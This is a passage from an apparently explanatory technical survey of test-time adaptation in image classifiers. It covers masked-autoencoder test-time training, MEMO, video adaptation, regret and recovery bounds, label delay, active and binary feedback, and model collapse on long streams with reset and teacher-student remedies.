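*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) replaced the task of predicting rotation with filling in missing parts of the image. A masked autoencoder divides an image into patches, typically 196, and hides 75% of them. An encoder turns the visible patches into features, and a small decoder predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixels.

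The researchers began with a large vision transformer that others had already trained to reconstruct images on ImageNet. They froze its encoder and trained a smaller transformer to classify images from the encoder's features. Training the encoder for classification as well made the model more accurate on average without test-time training. But it worked poorly with test-time training, because the classifier came to depend on features that the encoder lost as it adapted to reconstruction.

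For each test image, the system takes 20 gradient steps on the reconstruction loss. Each step uses 128 copies of the image with different patches hidden. The system then classifies the complete image and restores the original weights. Accuracy also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With AdamW, a common choice, too many steps reduced accuracy. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy was still rising after 20 steps, which makes it the safer optimizer when there are no labels to show when to stop.

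Test-time training raised average accuracy on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 32.1% with the frozen model to 43.3%. The stronger baseline, a frozen model whose encoder was also trained for classification, scored 34.4%, about nine points below test-time training. In fog, accuracy rose from 38.6% with the first frozen model to 44.7%. It also rose from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that popular models tend to get wrong, and from 31.3% to 38.9% on artistic versions of ImageNet's classes. On yearbook portraits taken decades apart, the gains were only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

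These gains from single images are much larger than those from rotation, although the two studies used very different networks. Reconstruction also helped on classes photographed from above, where rotation reduced accuracy. Still, Gandelsman and colleagues caution that reconstruction may not produce useful features for every task or shift.

They also criticize the gradient explanation for leaving open which auxiliary tasks have gradients that agree with classification. Their alternative is a trade-off between bias and variance. A fixed model is biased toward its training conditions, while a model trained only on one foggy photograph would depend too much on that photograph's peculiarities. They study a simplified linear model that mixes the two sources of evidence:

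M(α) = (1 − α)Σ + α x̃x̃ᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, x̃ is the corrupted test input, and α is the weight on x̃. The model predicts from the direction in which M varies most. For a family of corruptions that rotate the input space, some α above zero provably gives a lower average error than the fixed model, where α = 0. The proof supports learning from a single input but doesn't show how large α should be.

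### Agreement across altered copies

Test-time training requires a model already trained on the auxiliary task. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) removed this requirement. It makes B altered copies of an image, for example by changing its colors or shifting it slightly, and averages the predicted probabilities over the copies to get p̄. It then takes one gradient step on all the network's weights to reduce the entropy H(p̄), classifies the original image, and restores the weights.

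MEMO averages the predictions for all copies of an image before computing the entropy. Suppose a network labels one copy of a sign "stop" and another "yield", each with full confidence. Each prediction has an entropy of zero, so ordinary entropy minimization would change nothing. The average prediction is 50% for each label, with an entropy of 0.69, so MEMO pushes the network toward giving both copies the same label, though that label can still be wrong.

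A fixed classifier can also average its predictions over altered copies of an input without learning anything. Comparing against it shows whether the weight update is worthwhile. The table gives mean corruption error on ImageNet-C and the ordinary error rate on ImageNet-A, and lower is better for both.

| Source model and test set | Unchanged | Averaged over copies | Single-image statistics | MEMO |
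|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 76.7% | 77.9% | 71.4% | 69.9% |
| Robust vision transformer, ImageNet-C | 49.4% | 53.0% | 48.0% | 40.6% |
| Robust vision transformer, ImageNet-A | 73.9% | 68.9% | 74.4% | 69.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram, ImageNet-A | 54.9% | 49.1% | 58.9% | 43.2% |

MEMO normally includes the blended single-image statistics described earlier, which account for most of its gain with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. MEMO's update adds much more for the robust transformer on the same test, but on ImageNet-A that model did slightly better with plain averaging than with MEMO. On CIFAR-10-C, averaging reduced a smaller network's error from 22.5% to 19.9%, and MEMO reduced it to 19.6%.

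The most encouraging result came from the heavily pretrained ResNeXt-101. New statistics made this model less accurate, but MEMO reduced its error by nearly 12 points, so adaptation can still help a strong source model. The researchers left out the single-image statistics for this model.

MEMO depends on restoring the weights. When Zhang, Levine and Finn let updates accumulate in preliminary experiments, the network tended to end up giving every image the same label with maximum confidence.

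### Recent video frames as evidence

In a video, the previous few frames usually show the same scene under the same conditions, so they can provide more evidence without labels. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023), Wang, Sun and colleagues tested this on segmentation, in which a system outlines objects or labels every pixel.

They trained a network jointly to segment images and to reconstruct them with 80% of the patches hidden. During a video, the network takes one gradient step on the reconstruction task before each prediction, using frames sampled from the latest 16, which cover 1.6 seconds. It keeps the updated weights for the next frame and resets them for each new video. The first results column below measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones in urban driving videos (KITTI-STEP). The second measures how accurately the network finds and outlines individual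 objects in everyday scenes (COCO Videos). Both are scores out of 100.

| System | Driving videos | Everyday videos |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, jointly trained | 52.5 | 16.5 |
| Tent | 52.2 | 16.6 |
| Test-time training, reset after each frame | 52.5 | 35.4 |
| Test-time training on the whole video in advance | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| Test-time training on recent frames, weights carried forward | 54.3 | 37.6 |

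Carrying the weights forward from frame to frame produced all of the improvement on the driving videos, where learning from each frame separately gained nothing. On the everyday videos, learning from each frame separately produced most of the improvement. However, that dataset has only three videos of about five minutes each, so its large improvement may not hold for other videos.

Training on the whole video did worse than training on recent frames, even though it used more data and the researchers chose its best stopping point using the true labels. They argue that forgetting can help because frames from a previous room or street are no longer relevant. When they shuffled the driving frames, the recent-frame method did worse than the fixed model. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, the images shared one artificial corruption, and learning from more of them kept helping.

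A formula in the paper describes the trade-off. If k is the number of recent frames, the expected excess loss is at most

(k²β²d² + σ²/k) / 2c

Here d is the largest change from one frame to the next, β measures how strongly such changes affect the loss, σ² is the variance of the mismatch between the two tasks' gradients, and c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The first term grows as older frames become less relevant. The second shrinks as averaging reduces noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

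k = (σ² / 2β²d²)^(1/3)

The best window is about 17 frames if βd is one hundredth of σ, and about four if the scene changes ten times as fast. This result assumes that the two gradients differ only by random noise that averages to zero, which is a much stronger condition than a positive inner product. An engineer should therefore choose the window by experiment, using video that changes as fast as the system's real input.

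On the driving validation videos, taking a majority vote over the fixed model's predictions for 100 altered copies of each frame raised its score by 1.2 points without any learning at test time, compared with 1.6 for test-time training. Combining the two methods gave roughly the sum of their gains, so they seem to correct different errors.

### Later designs

The scores in this section come from work published between 2020 and 2023, so they can't show how these methods compare with those available in 2026. Even in 2021, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reported that entropy minimization and training on the model's own predicted labels outperformed test-time training with an auxiliary task.

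In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues still count self-supervised tasks among five main sources of feedback for adapting systems. They consider these tasks suitable for large shifts where the input's structure remains informative, and list a mismatch between the auxiliary and main tasks as a common cause of failure. Several newer methods address that mismatch. CTA aligns a self-supervised encoder with a supervised one to make their gradients more compatible, and SR-TTT feeds the main task's segmentation into the reconstruction branch. IT³ instead trains the model to be idempotent, meaning that applying it again to its own output should leave the answer unchanged.

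Another line of work, including *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023), builds the update into the network's layers and learns the reconstruction task itself during training.

### Cost compared with one forward pass

Sun and colleagues estimate that their method takes 2 × (batch size) × (number of steps) times as long as a single forward pass. With a batch of 32 copies, for example, the standard version would take about 640 times as long and the online version 64 times as long. A graphics processor can handle many copies at once, so the actual delay may be shorter than estimated.

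| Method | Steps per image | Copies or frames per step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, standard | 10 | B | about 20B forward passes |
| Rotation, online | 1 | B | about 2B forward passes |
| Masked autoencoder | 20 | 128 | about 1,300 forward passes |
| MEMO, 64 copies | 1 | 64 | 0.97 s, against 0.025 s |
| MEMO, 4 copies | 1 | 4 | 0.10 s, against 0.025 s |
| Video frames | 1 | a sample from the last 16 | 4.1 s, against 1.8 s |

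The masked-autoencoder figure is a rough estimate from the same formula. It accounts for the encoder processing only a quarter of each image, but ignores the decoder. MEMO's time is compared with that of one pass using single-image statistics, which should take about as long as an ordinary forward pass. Most of MEMO's extra time went into creating and classifying the altered copies. With 64 copies, averaging the predictions without updating the weights took 0.77 seconds, so the update added about 0.2 seconds.

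Sun and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the extra computation. In preliminary tests, one larger step worked almost as well as ten small ones. They also suggest adapting only to images with a high rotation loss. In their experiments, about 80% of images fell below the threshold, and most of the classifier's mistakes were among the other 20%.

Comparisons for live systems have to include this time, and *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* found that simple, fast methods can then outperform more sophisticated ones. The break-even rule from earlier gives a rough test for the video method. If frames arrive just slowly enough for the fixed model to keep up and missed frames score zero, the adapted model's score must be at least 2.3 times the fixed model's (4.1/1.8). The everyday videos roughly reach this ratio, but on the driving videos the adapted score is only 1.03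 times as high. The driving videos run at ten frames per second, so on the study's hardware even the fixed model would be too slow for a moving car.

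## Online learning with labels and its guarantees

The systems described so far never get feedback on whether their predictions were right, but some deployed systems do. A car that misreads a distant sign may get a clear view of it seconds later. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of doctors who track patients after surgery and may need weeks of tests to tell recovery from complications. A system can also request human labels for a few inputs.

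With labels, the system can take gradient steps on the classification loss itself, so it doesn't need a proxy loss that agrees with it. The system can also detect a change in the labeling rule, such as the freight company's new way of sorting signs, which it can't detect from unlabeled photographs. Labels also let the system count its mistakes, which makes it possible to prove guarantees about them.

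### Regret

In the standard theory of online learning, labels arrive at once. At step t the learner predicts with weights θ_t, receives the label, incurs the loss ℓ_t(θ_t), and updates. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model:

Regret(T) = Σ_t ℓ_t(θ_t) − min_θ Σ_t ℓ_t(θ)

Choosing the best fixed model requires seeing the whole labeled stream first. That model does at least as well on the stream as the source model, so a learner with low regret does nearly as well as the source model, or better, on average. Methods that don't use labels need further assumptions to guarantee this.

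Gradient steps achieve low regret if the loss is convex. Let u be the best fixed weights, D their distance from the starting weights, g_t the gradient at step t, and G the longest that any gradient can be. One step changes the squared distance to u as follows:

‖θ_{t+1} − u‖² = ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2η g_t·(θ_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖²

Convexity means that ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(u) ≤ g_t·(θ_t − u). Adding up all T steps cancels every distance except the first and last, which leaves

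Regret(T) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

With η = D/(G√T), the regret bound equals DG√T. The loss is convex if the system retrains only its final layer, but not if it retrains a whole deep network.

Suppose that DG = 1, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the stream has 10,000 inputs. The total excess loss is then at most √10,000 = 100, an average of 0.01 per input. The bound doesn't restrict which inputs the excess loss falls on, so the system could get each of the first 100 inputs after a change completely wrong and match the best fixed model on the other 9,900. For a car's camera taking ten frames per second, that would mean ten seconds of errors as the car enters fog.

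The first inputs after a change are the novel ones, so a system can have low regret and still fail on every novel input until similar ones become familiar. Plotting accuracy against the number of inputs since the last change shows how the system handles novel inputs.

Regret also sets a low standard when no fixed model suits the whole stream. If the freight company reverses its rule halfway through, the best fixed model may be right only half the time, and a system that is right half the time would have no regret. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a model that may change at every step:

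Dynamic regret(T) = Σ_t ℓ_t(θ_t) − Σ_t ℓ_t(u_t)

u_t is usually the best set of weights for the conditions at time t. The guarantee weakens as these weights change more. If P is the total distance between consecutive u_t, the best general bounds for convex losses grow as √(T(1 + P)). Ignoring constants, the bound on average excess loss over 10,000 inputs is 0.01 when P = 0, 0.1 when P = 99, and 1 when P = 9,999, which guarantees nothing. Dynamic regret is still a sum over the stream, so the excess loss can be concentrated just after each change.

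### Recovery without labels

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, instead ask how long the bad period after a change lasts when no labels arrive. In their basic setting, conditions change once and then stay the same. The excess risk E_t is the system's expected classification loss at time t minus that of a comparison model. For a target ε and a failure probability δ, the recovery complexity is

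τ(ε, δ) = the smallest t such that P(E_u > ε) ≤ δ for every u ≥ t

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it is the number of batches after which the excess at any given batch has at most a 10% chance of being above 0.05.

The comparison model is the one with the lowest expected proxy loss near the source weights. A learner without labels can follow only the proxy loss, so even unlimited data would lead it to this model, and it might never reach the model with the lowest classification loss. "Recovery" is therefore a weaker achievement than it sounds. For example, if the proxy loss is entropy and the lowest-entropy model classifies foggy stop signs as yield signs, a system that makes the same mistake counts as fully recovered.

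How bad the comparison model can be depends on how well the two losses agree. Zhou and colleagues assume a stronger version of the gradient condition from test-time training:

∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

Here ψ is the expected proxy loss, ℓ is the expected classification loss, α > 0 measures the strength of the agreement, and ζ ≥ 0 allows for some systematic disagreement. At the comparison model ∇ψ is zero, so ‖∇ℓ‖² is at most ζ/α. A further assumption is that ‖∇ℓ‖² is at least 2μ times the amount by which ℓ exceeds its minimum. Under these assumptions, the comparison model's classification loss is within ζ/(2αμ) of the lowest loss that any nearby model can achieve. If ζ = 0, the two losses are equal.

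With ζ = 0, they prove that any method relying on noisy proxy gradients needs at least roughly

C / (Bα²ε)

batches to recover, up to a constant factor. B is the batch size, and C ≥ 1 measures the correlation between successive inputs. Ordinary gradient descent recovers within about the same number, multiplied by a logarithmic factor that grows slowly with the size of the shift. There is therefore little room for a cleverer update rule unless it has better feedback or stronger assumptions.

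Speed and accuracy trade off. Halving the target ε roughly doubles the recovery time, and halving α quadruples it. Larger batches reduce the number of batches needed for recovery but not the number of inputs. In a simulation with a single adjustable weight, recovery took an average of 323.5 batches of one input, 19 batches of 16 (304 inputs), or 6 batches of 64 (384 inputs).

Correlated inputs slow recovery because they repeat much of the same information. Zhou and colleagues set C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ), where ϱ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the dependence between inputs fades more slowly. With ϱ = 0.25, C is 5, so a batch of 64 video frames may carry only about as much information as 13 independent images.

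If the gradients disagree systematically, waiting longer may not be enough. The guarantee for gradient descent requires ζ/(αμ) ≤ εδ/2. For example, if ζ/(αμ) is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, ε must be at least 0.02. Zhou and colleagues' theorem shows that meeting this condition is enough for gradient descent, but it doesn't establish their claim that no algorithm can guarantee recovery beyond this limit.

For a stream of T batches with K shifts, the expected share of time spent above the target error is at most

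δ + (K + 1)τ/T

With 10,000 batches, nine shifts, a recovery time of 100 batches and δ = 0.05, the bound allows the system to miss its target up to 15% of the time. With 99 shifts, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The same formula applies to gradual change treated as a series of small steps, but the target must then be less ambitious.

The theory applies to a small region around the source weights and assumes that the proxy loss is strongly convex there, an assumption real networks may not satisfy. Experiments with Tent support the theory's central idea. On CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, the entropy and classification gradients agreed on average, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each dataset. The researchers then rearranged the ImageNet-C streams to make successive inputs more correlated. At the strongest correlation, the measured agreement fell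 from 0.171 to −0.028, and Tent's average gain of 14.7 points became a loss of nearly 13.

The sign of the agreement was a better guide to Tent's effect than its size. Agreement was weakest on CIFAR-10-C, at 0.066, yet Tent's gain was largest there, at 23 points.

### Copying recent labels

When labels arrive immediately, a system can achieve high accuracy without using its inputs. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* on two streams of photographs in chronological order. Online continual learning means learning from such a labeled stream while retaining earlier knowledge. The CGLM stream contains photographs of landmarks from 10,788 classes, and the task in CLOC is to identify which of about 700 places a photograph comes from.

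A "blind" classifier ignores the photograph and outputs the most common of the last few labels. Copying the latest label gave 50% accuracy on CGLM, where random guessing would give 0.01%. Outputting the most common of the last ten labels gave 17% on CLOC. This probably works because people upload several photographs of one place in a row.

Neural networks can exploit the same pattern. The researchers built OverAdapt, which freezes all but the final layer of a pretrained network and always trains that layer on the newest images. It scored 82% on CGLM during the stream, but only 5% at the end on separate test images covering the whole stream.

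Copying the last label would also give high accuracy on road signs. Suppose each sign appears in 20 consecutive frames and the next sign is always of a different type. A system that repeats the last label is right on 19 frames out of 20, or 95%, but wrong on the first frame of every new sign. Average accuracy, like regret, does not show that the failures occur at moments of change.

Hammoud and colleagues recommend testing each update on images further ahead in the stream. The gap should be just long enough for the blind classifier's accuracy to fall to chance, which took 256 images on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. With this gap, systems trained on the newest images lost about 70 points on CGLM and fell below systems trained on random samples of everything seen, whose accuracy hardly changed. Training on old examples helped systems classify new ones, so fast adaptation doesn't necessarily require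 forgetting old examples.

### Late labels

Csaba and colleagues measured the cost of waiting for labels. In their tests, a network predicts each new batch, receives the labels for a batch from d steps earlier, and trains on those and on stored older examples. On CLOC, with 128 photographs per step, accuracy changed as follows:

| Delay in steps | Delay in photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
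| 10 | 1,280 | 15.8% |
| 50 | 6,400 | 12.8% |
| 100 | 12,800 | 11.7% |

About half of the loss came from the first ten steps. Label copying may explain part of this, because the blind classifier scored 17% on the same dataset and a delay removes the recent labels that copying depends on. The drop therefore probably overstates how quickly the network's knowledge of the photographs became outdated.

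Csaba and colleagues tested 12 methods that adapt to the newest images before their labels arrive, including test-time adaptation, self-supervised learning and training on predicted labels. With the same amount of computation, none beat a network that ignored the unlabeled images and trained only on images whose labels had arrived. They attribute this mainly to the computation needed to process unlabeled images, which leaves less for learning from labeled ones.

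Csaba and colleagues' method uses the new images to choose which stored examples to train on. It predicts a class for each new image, finds stored examples whose true label is that class, and favors those with the most similar features. It then trains on them with their correct labels. This resembles the runtime learning hypothesis that the human brain retrieves good examples for the task at hand. Csaba and colleagues report that their method outperformed the others and in some cases recovered all the accuracy lost to the label delay. However, it needs stored examples that resemble the new conditions, so it may help little the first time a car drives in fog.

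### A changing mix of classes

If only the proportions of the classes change, the system doesn't need to update its network. Under this kind of label shift, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected probabilities:

p_T(y | x) ∝ p_S(y | x) × p_T(y) / p_S(y)

Suppose stop and speed-limit signs were equally common in training, and the classifier gives a blurred sign probabilities of 0.6 for "stop" and 0.4 for "speed limit". On a motorway where 10% of signs are stop signs, the correction multiplies these probabilities by 0.2 and 1.8. After rescaling, they are 0.14 and 0.86, so the label changes to "speed limit".

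In online label shift, the class proportions keep changing, so the system has to keep estimating them. With labels, it can count the classes among recent inputs. Including labels from older inputs reduces random error but makes the estimate slower to follow a change.

Without labels, it can use the classifier's known error rates. Suppose that the classifier recognizes 90% of stop signs and mistakes 20% of speed-limit signs for stop signs. If a share p of the signs are stop signs, it will output "stop" for a share

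q = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

If it outputs "stop" for 27% of recent signs, p is about 0.1. The system can also estimate its classification loss under the new mix by taking its average loss on each class in stored labeled data and weighting these averages by the estimated class proportions. This estimate is unbiased if the estimated proportions are unbiased, so regret guarantees can still hold without labels for the new inputs.

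All of this assumes that each class looks the same as before. If fog reduces the share of recognized stop signs from 90% to 50%, the classifier will output "stop" for only 23% of signs, and the formula will give p = 0.04 when p is still 0.1. Estimating p by counting true labels avoids this error.

### Asking for a few labels

A person can't label every input, so the system may have to choose which ones to ask about. Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced this setting with a method called SimATTA. For each batch it does the following:

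1. Let a frozen copy of the source model label the images it is confident about.
2. Group the uncertain images with those a person has already labeled, according to their features.
3. For each group with no labeled image yet, ask for the label of the image nearest its center.
4. Train on both sets of labels.

The confident images stand in for the original training data and help the model retain what it learned from that data. In a separate test, training on 300 confident images left the loss low on the original kind of data (0.06) but high on the new kind (1.88). Training on 300 uncertain images gave a higher loss on the original kind (0.85) but a lower loss on the new kind (0.77), so each set compensates for the other's weakness.

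Gui and colleagues also prove that labels improve the best available error bound. If all training examples have equal weight, the bound on the excess error falls from A + B to λA + B. Here λ is the share of training examples that resemble the source data, A measures how far the new conditions differ from the old, and B shrinks as the training set grows. If a tenth of the examples are newly labeled, λ is 0.9 and the first term shrinks by a tenth. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, but experiments suggest that labels can help a great deal.

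The researchers tested the method on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. The source model was trained on photographs and then given the other styles one after another. The first three systems in the table received no labels.

| System | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Photographs, afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 59.4% | 28.0% | 42.9% | 99.7% |
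| New normalization statistics | 68.1% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 98.7% |
| Tent | 67.3% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 97.6% |
| SimATTA, fewer than 300 labels | 76.9% | 70.9% | 75.4% | 98.8% |

SimATTA improved accuracy by 6 to 21 points over new statistics. Careful selection probably accounts for little of this gain. When the researchers instead collected all the images first and trained on 300 chosen at random, final accuracy was 81.2% on art, 80.8% on cartoons and 84.3% on sketches, compared with 84.7%, 83.1% and 83.8% for SimATTA.

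Checking a label is often quicker than supplying one. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes and made errors 12.7% of the time. Simple yes-or-no comparisons took them 1.6 seconds, with errors 0.8% of the time. The paper's method, BiTTA, uses yes-or-no feedback on whether its predictions are correct for three images in each batch of 64.

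BiTTA runs the network several times with random activations switched off and averages the predictions. It selects the three images whose predicted labels have the lowest average probability and gets yes-or-no feedback on whether each label is correct. It raises a label's probability after a "yes" and lowers it after a "no". For the remaining images, it raises the probability of the predicted label whenever the averaged prediction agrees with the network's ordinary prediction.

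The table shows average accuracy when conditions changed without a reset. Tent and SAR received as many yes-or-no answers as BiTTA, about randomly chosen images.

| System | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 57.2% | 33.2% | 21.5% | 43.4% |
| New statistics, no answers | 78.4% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 61.8% |
| Tent with answers | 80.5% | 20.9% | 8.2% | 63.5% |
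| SAR with answers | 83.8% | 60.7% | 39.8% | 62.3% |
| BiTTA | 87.2% | 62.5% | 40.9% | 75.6% |

Lee and colleagues report that BiTTA beat earlier methods by an average of 13.3 points, but its lead over SAR was only 1 to 3.4 points on the three corruption datasets and much larger on PACS. Tent scored below the source model on two datasets even with feedback, so a little feedback doesn't necessarily fix an unstable method.

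On CIFAR-10-C, BiTTA scored 87.2% with answers, 82.6% without them, and 58.9% when it learned from the answers alone. The answers thus provided about 15% of its gain over the source model, and unlabeled images provided most of the rest. Labels may matter more for changes of style, where both studies found larger gains over new statistics alone. However, neither study reports this comparison on PACS.

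These experiments assumed that the answers were correct. When Lee and colleagues had the vision-language model GPT-4o supply full labels to SimATTA, GPT-4o mislabeled 40% of the images on average, and SimATTA's accuracy fell sharply. A newer model might do better, but an engineer should measure its error rate under the new conditions before training on its labels.

Labels can also show whether the system should be adapting at all, which is the purpose of risk monitoring. These labels must be for randomly chosen inputs, because the uncertain ones that BiTTA selects would make the system's accuracy look too low. To find out whether the adapted model is better than the source model, a person needs to label only inputs on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, 50 labels chosen at random from that group are about as informative as 500 chosen from the whole stream.

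## Keeping updates stable over long streams

When an adapting system keeps its updates, each one builds on all the earlier ones, so mistakes can accumulate. Some systems eventually collapse, meaning they become less accurate than their unchanged source model. In the most extreme cases, the system gives every input the same label.

### How a model collapses

Entropy minimization can cause collapse even in a classifier with a single adjustable number. Suppose half the signs on a road are stop signs and half are yield signs. Let s be the score for "stop" minus the score for "yield", so the classifier outputs "stop" when s is positive. In clear weather, s is 2 for stop signs and −2 for yield signs. Fog raises both values by the same amount, and the classifier can adapt only by adding a bias b to every s.

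By the gradient formula given earlier, each image pushes b in the direction of its current label with a strength of |s|p(1 − p). If the fog raises the scores by 1, stop signs score 3 and yield signs −1. The yield signs push harder (0.20 against 0.14), so b falls and partly cancels the effect of the fog. If the fog raises the scores by 1.7, the same rule leads to collapse:

1. Stop signs score 3.7 and yield signs −0.3. Every label is still correct, but the yield signs are so close to the boundary that they push less hard than the stop signs (0.07 against 0.09), and b rises.
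2. The yield signs' scores pass zero, and the classifier starts to label them "stop".
3. These errors become training signals. The yield signs now push b upward too, which makes the classifier more confident in its mistakes.
4. The classifier labels every sign "stop", and its entropy approaches zero as b grows.

The turning point is a shift of about 1.6. When clear weather returns, the damage doesn't reverse. If b has reached 5, the clear-weather scores are 7 and 3, so every image still pushes b upward. In a network with many classes, the predictions may first narrow to a few classes.

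*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) found similar outcomes in a small model with one batch normalization layer and one linear layer. Depending on the noise in the data, Tent either raised accuracy to a stable level or raised it briefly before the model collapsed. The small model also predicts that weights keep growing as entropy falls. The weights grew in a full-sized network too, but they exploded only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size gives no early warning of collapse.

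### A benchmark long enough to show collapse

To test adaptation without resets, researchers usually join ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 5 into a single stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues found this stream too short to show whether some methods would collapse. The corruptions also change abruptly and differ greatly in difficulty, so accuracy may fall only because the next corruption is harder.

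Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to each image. To move smoothly from blur to noise, for example, the researchers lower the severity of the blur or raise that of the noise by 0.25 at each step. They choose whichever change keeps the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 closest to a target of 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. To make these choices, they first measured the ResNet-50's accuracy on more than 463 million corrupted images.

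Each run contains 7.5 million images. Each difficulty level has nine runs, one for each combination of three corruption orders and three speeds (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step). The images come from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times on average, with different crops and corruptions. Random sampling keeps the classes well mixed, so CCC tests whether a system can withstand long exposure to changing appearances, but not long stretches of a single class.

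With a ResNet-50 and batches of 64 images, mean accuracy was:

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalization statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
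| RDumb (periodic resets) | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA beat EATA by two points on the shorter stream but fell to 1.1% on CCC-Medium. EATA, which adds a penalty for changing important weights, stayed well above the fixed classifier there. Statistics that are recomputed from each batch can't cause this kind of gradual collapse, because nothing carries over from one batch to the next.

EATA's penalty did not protect every network. With a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, EATA scored 38.5%, below the fixed classifier's 42.0%, and a stronger penalty didn't stabilize it. This failure was again not visible on the shorter stream, where EATA scored 44.4% against the fixed classifier's 40.1%.

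### Resetting the whole model

RDumb uses ETA's update rule but restores the source model every 1,000 batches. It scored 50.2% on CCC-Medium with the vision transformer and had the highest accuracy in every column of the table with ResNet-50. New normalization statistics alone account for 13.5 points of RDumb's 28.5-point gain on the joined ImageNet-C stream, so the gradient steps supplied about half. The split was almost the same on CCC-Medium.

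Maharana and colleagues exclude resets from their definition of continual adaptation, but engineers can still use them. A more elaborate method should at least beat RDumb, which periodically resets the model to its pretrained weights.

Resets work well because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On corruptions held out for tuning, it reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Let a(t) be the accuracy t batches after a reset. The average accuracy over an interval of length T is

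A(T) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ a(t) dt

and its derivative is (a(T) − A(T))/T. A longer interval therefore raises the average as long as the current accuracy is higher than the average since the last reset. An engineer can estimate the best interval from a labeled test stream, assuming that each interval in use will follow a similar curve.

Press and colleagues chose their interval by testing six values on the held-out corruptions:

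| Batches between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

Accuracy varied by less than one point between 500 and 2,000 batches, so the choice mattered little on this data. For a car, the time it takes to relearn matters more. At ten frames per second, 12,500 images take about 21 minutes, although much of the improvement may come earlier.

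Resets limit how long harm from updates can accumulate, but updates can still lower accuracy before the next reset. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer (another kind of vision transformer) scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb.

Resetting after every image, as MEMO does, prevents the system from learning across images. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* estimates MEMO's accuracy on a CCC-Medium run at 19.3%, compared with 27.3% for new statistics. The estimate is based on the first 623,000 images because the full run would have taken about 972 hours on one graphics processor.

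### Averaged teachers and partial restoration

CoTTA tries to prevent collapse without discarding everything at once. It runs two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. Gradient steps train the student to match the teacher's predictions. When the source model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly:

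θ_teacher ← βθ_teacher + (1 − β)θ_student

With the usual β of 0.999, one bad update to the student barely changes the teacher. CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the student's weights to their source values at every step.

At that rate, CoTTA restores each weight once per 1,000 steps on average, as often as RDumb. Yet CoTTA scored 7.7% on CCC-Medium, compared with 38.9% for RDumb. One likely reason is that when CoTTA restores a weight, the network's other weights have already drifted, and the student keeps learning from a teacher whose weights still reflect earlier mistakes.

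*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, published in September 2026, argues that averaging only delays collapse. After n steps, the teacher's weights are

βⁿθ₀ + (1 − β) Σ_i βⁿ⁻ⁱ θ_student,i

where θ₀ stands for the source weights. With β = 0.999, the source weights contribute 37% of this average after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A CCC run with batches of 64 has about 117,000 steps. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, all of which learned from the teacher's own predictions.

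The researchers tested this by freezing the teacher at the source weights (β = 1), although it still computed new normalization statistics for each batch. They used the student's predictions as the output. When they trained with CoTTA's matching loss and no other safeguards, mean accuracy on one pass through the ImageNet-C stream was similar with the averaged and frozen teachers, at 27.3% and 28.8%. After 20 passes, it was 7.9% with the averaged teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one.

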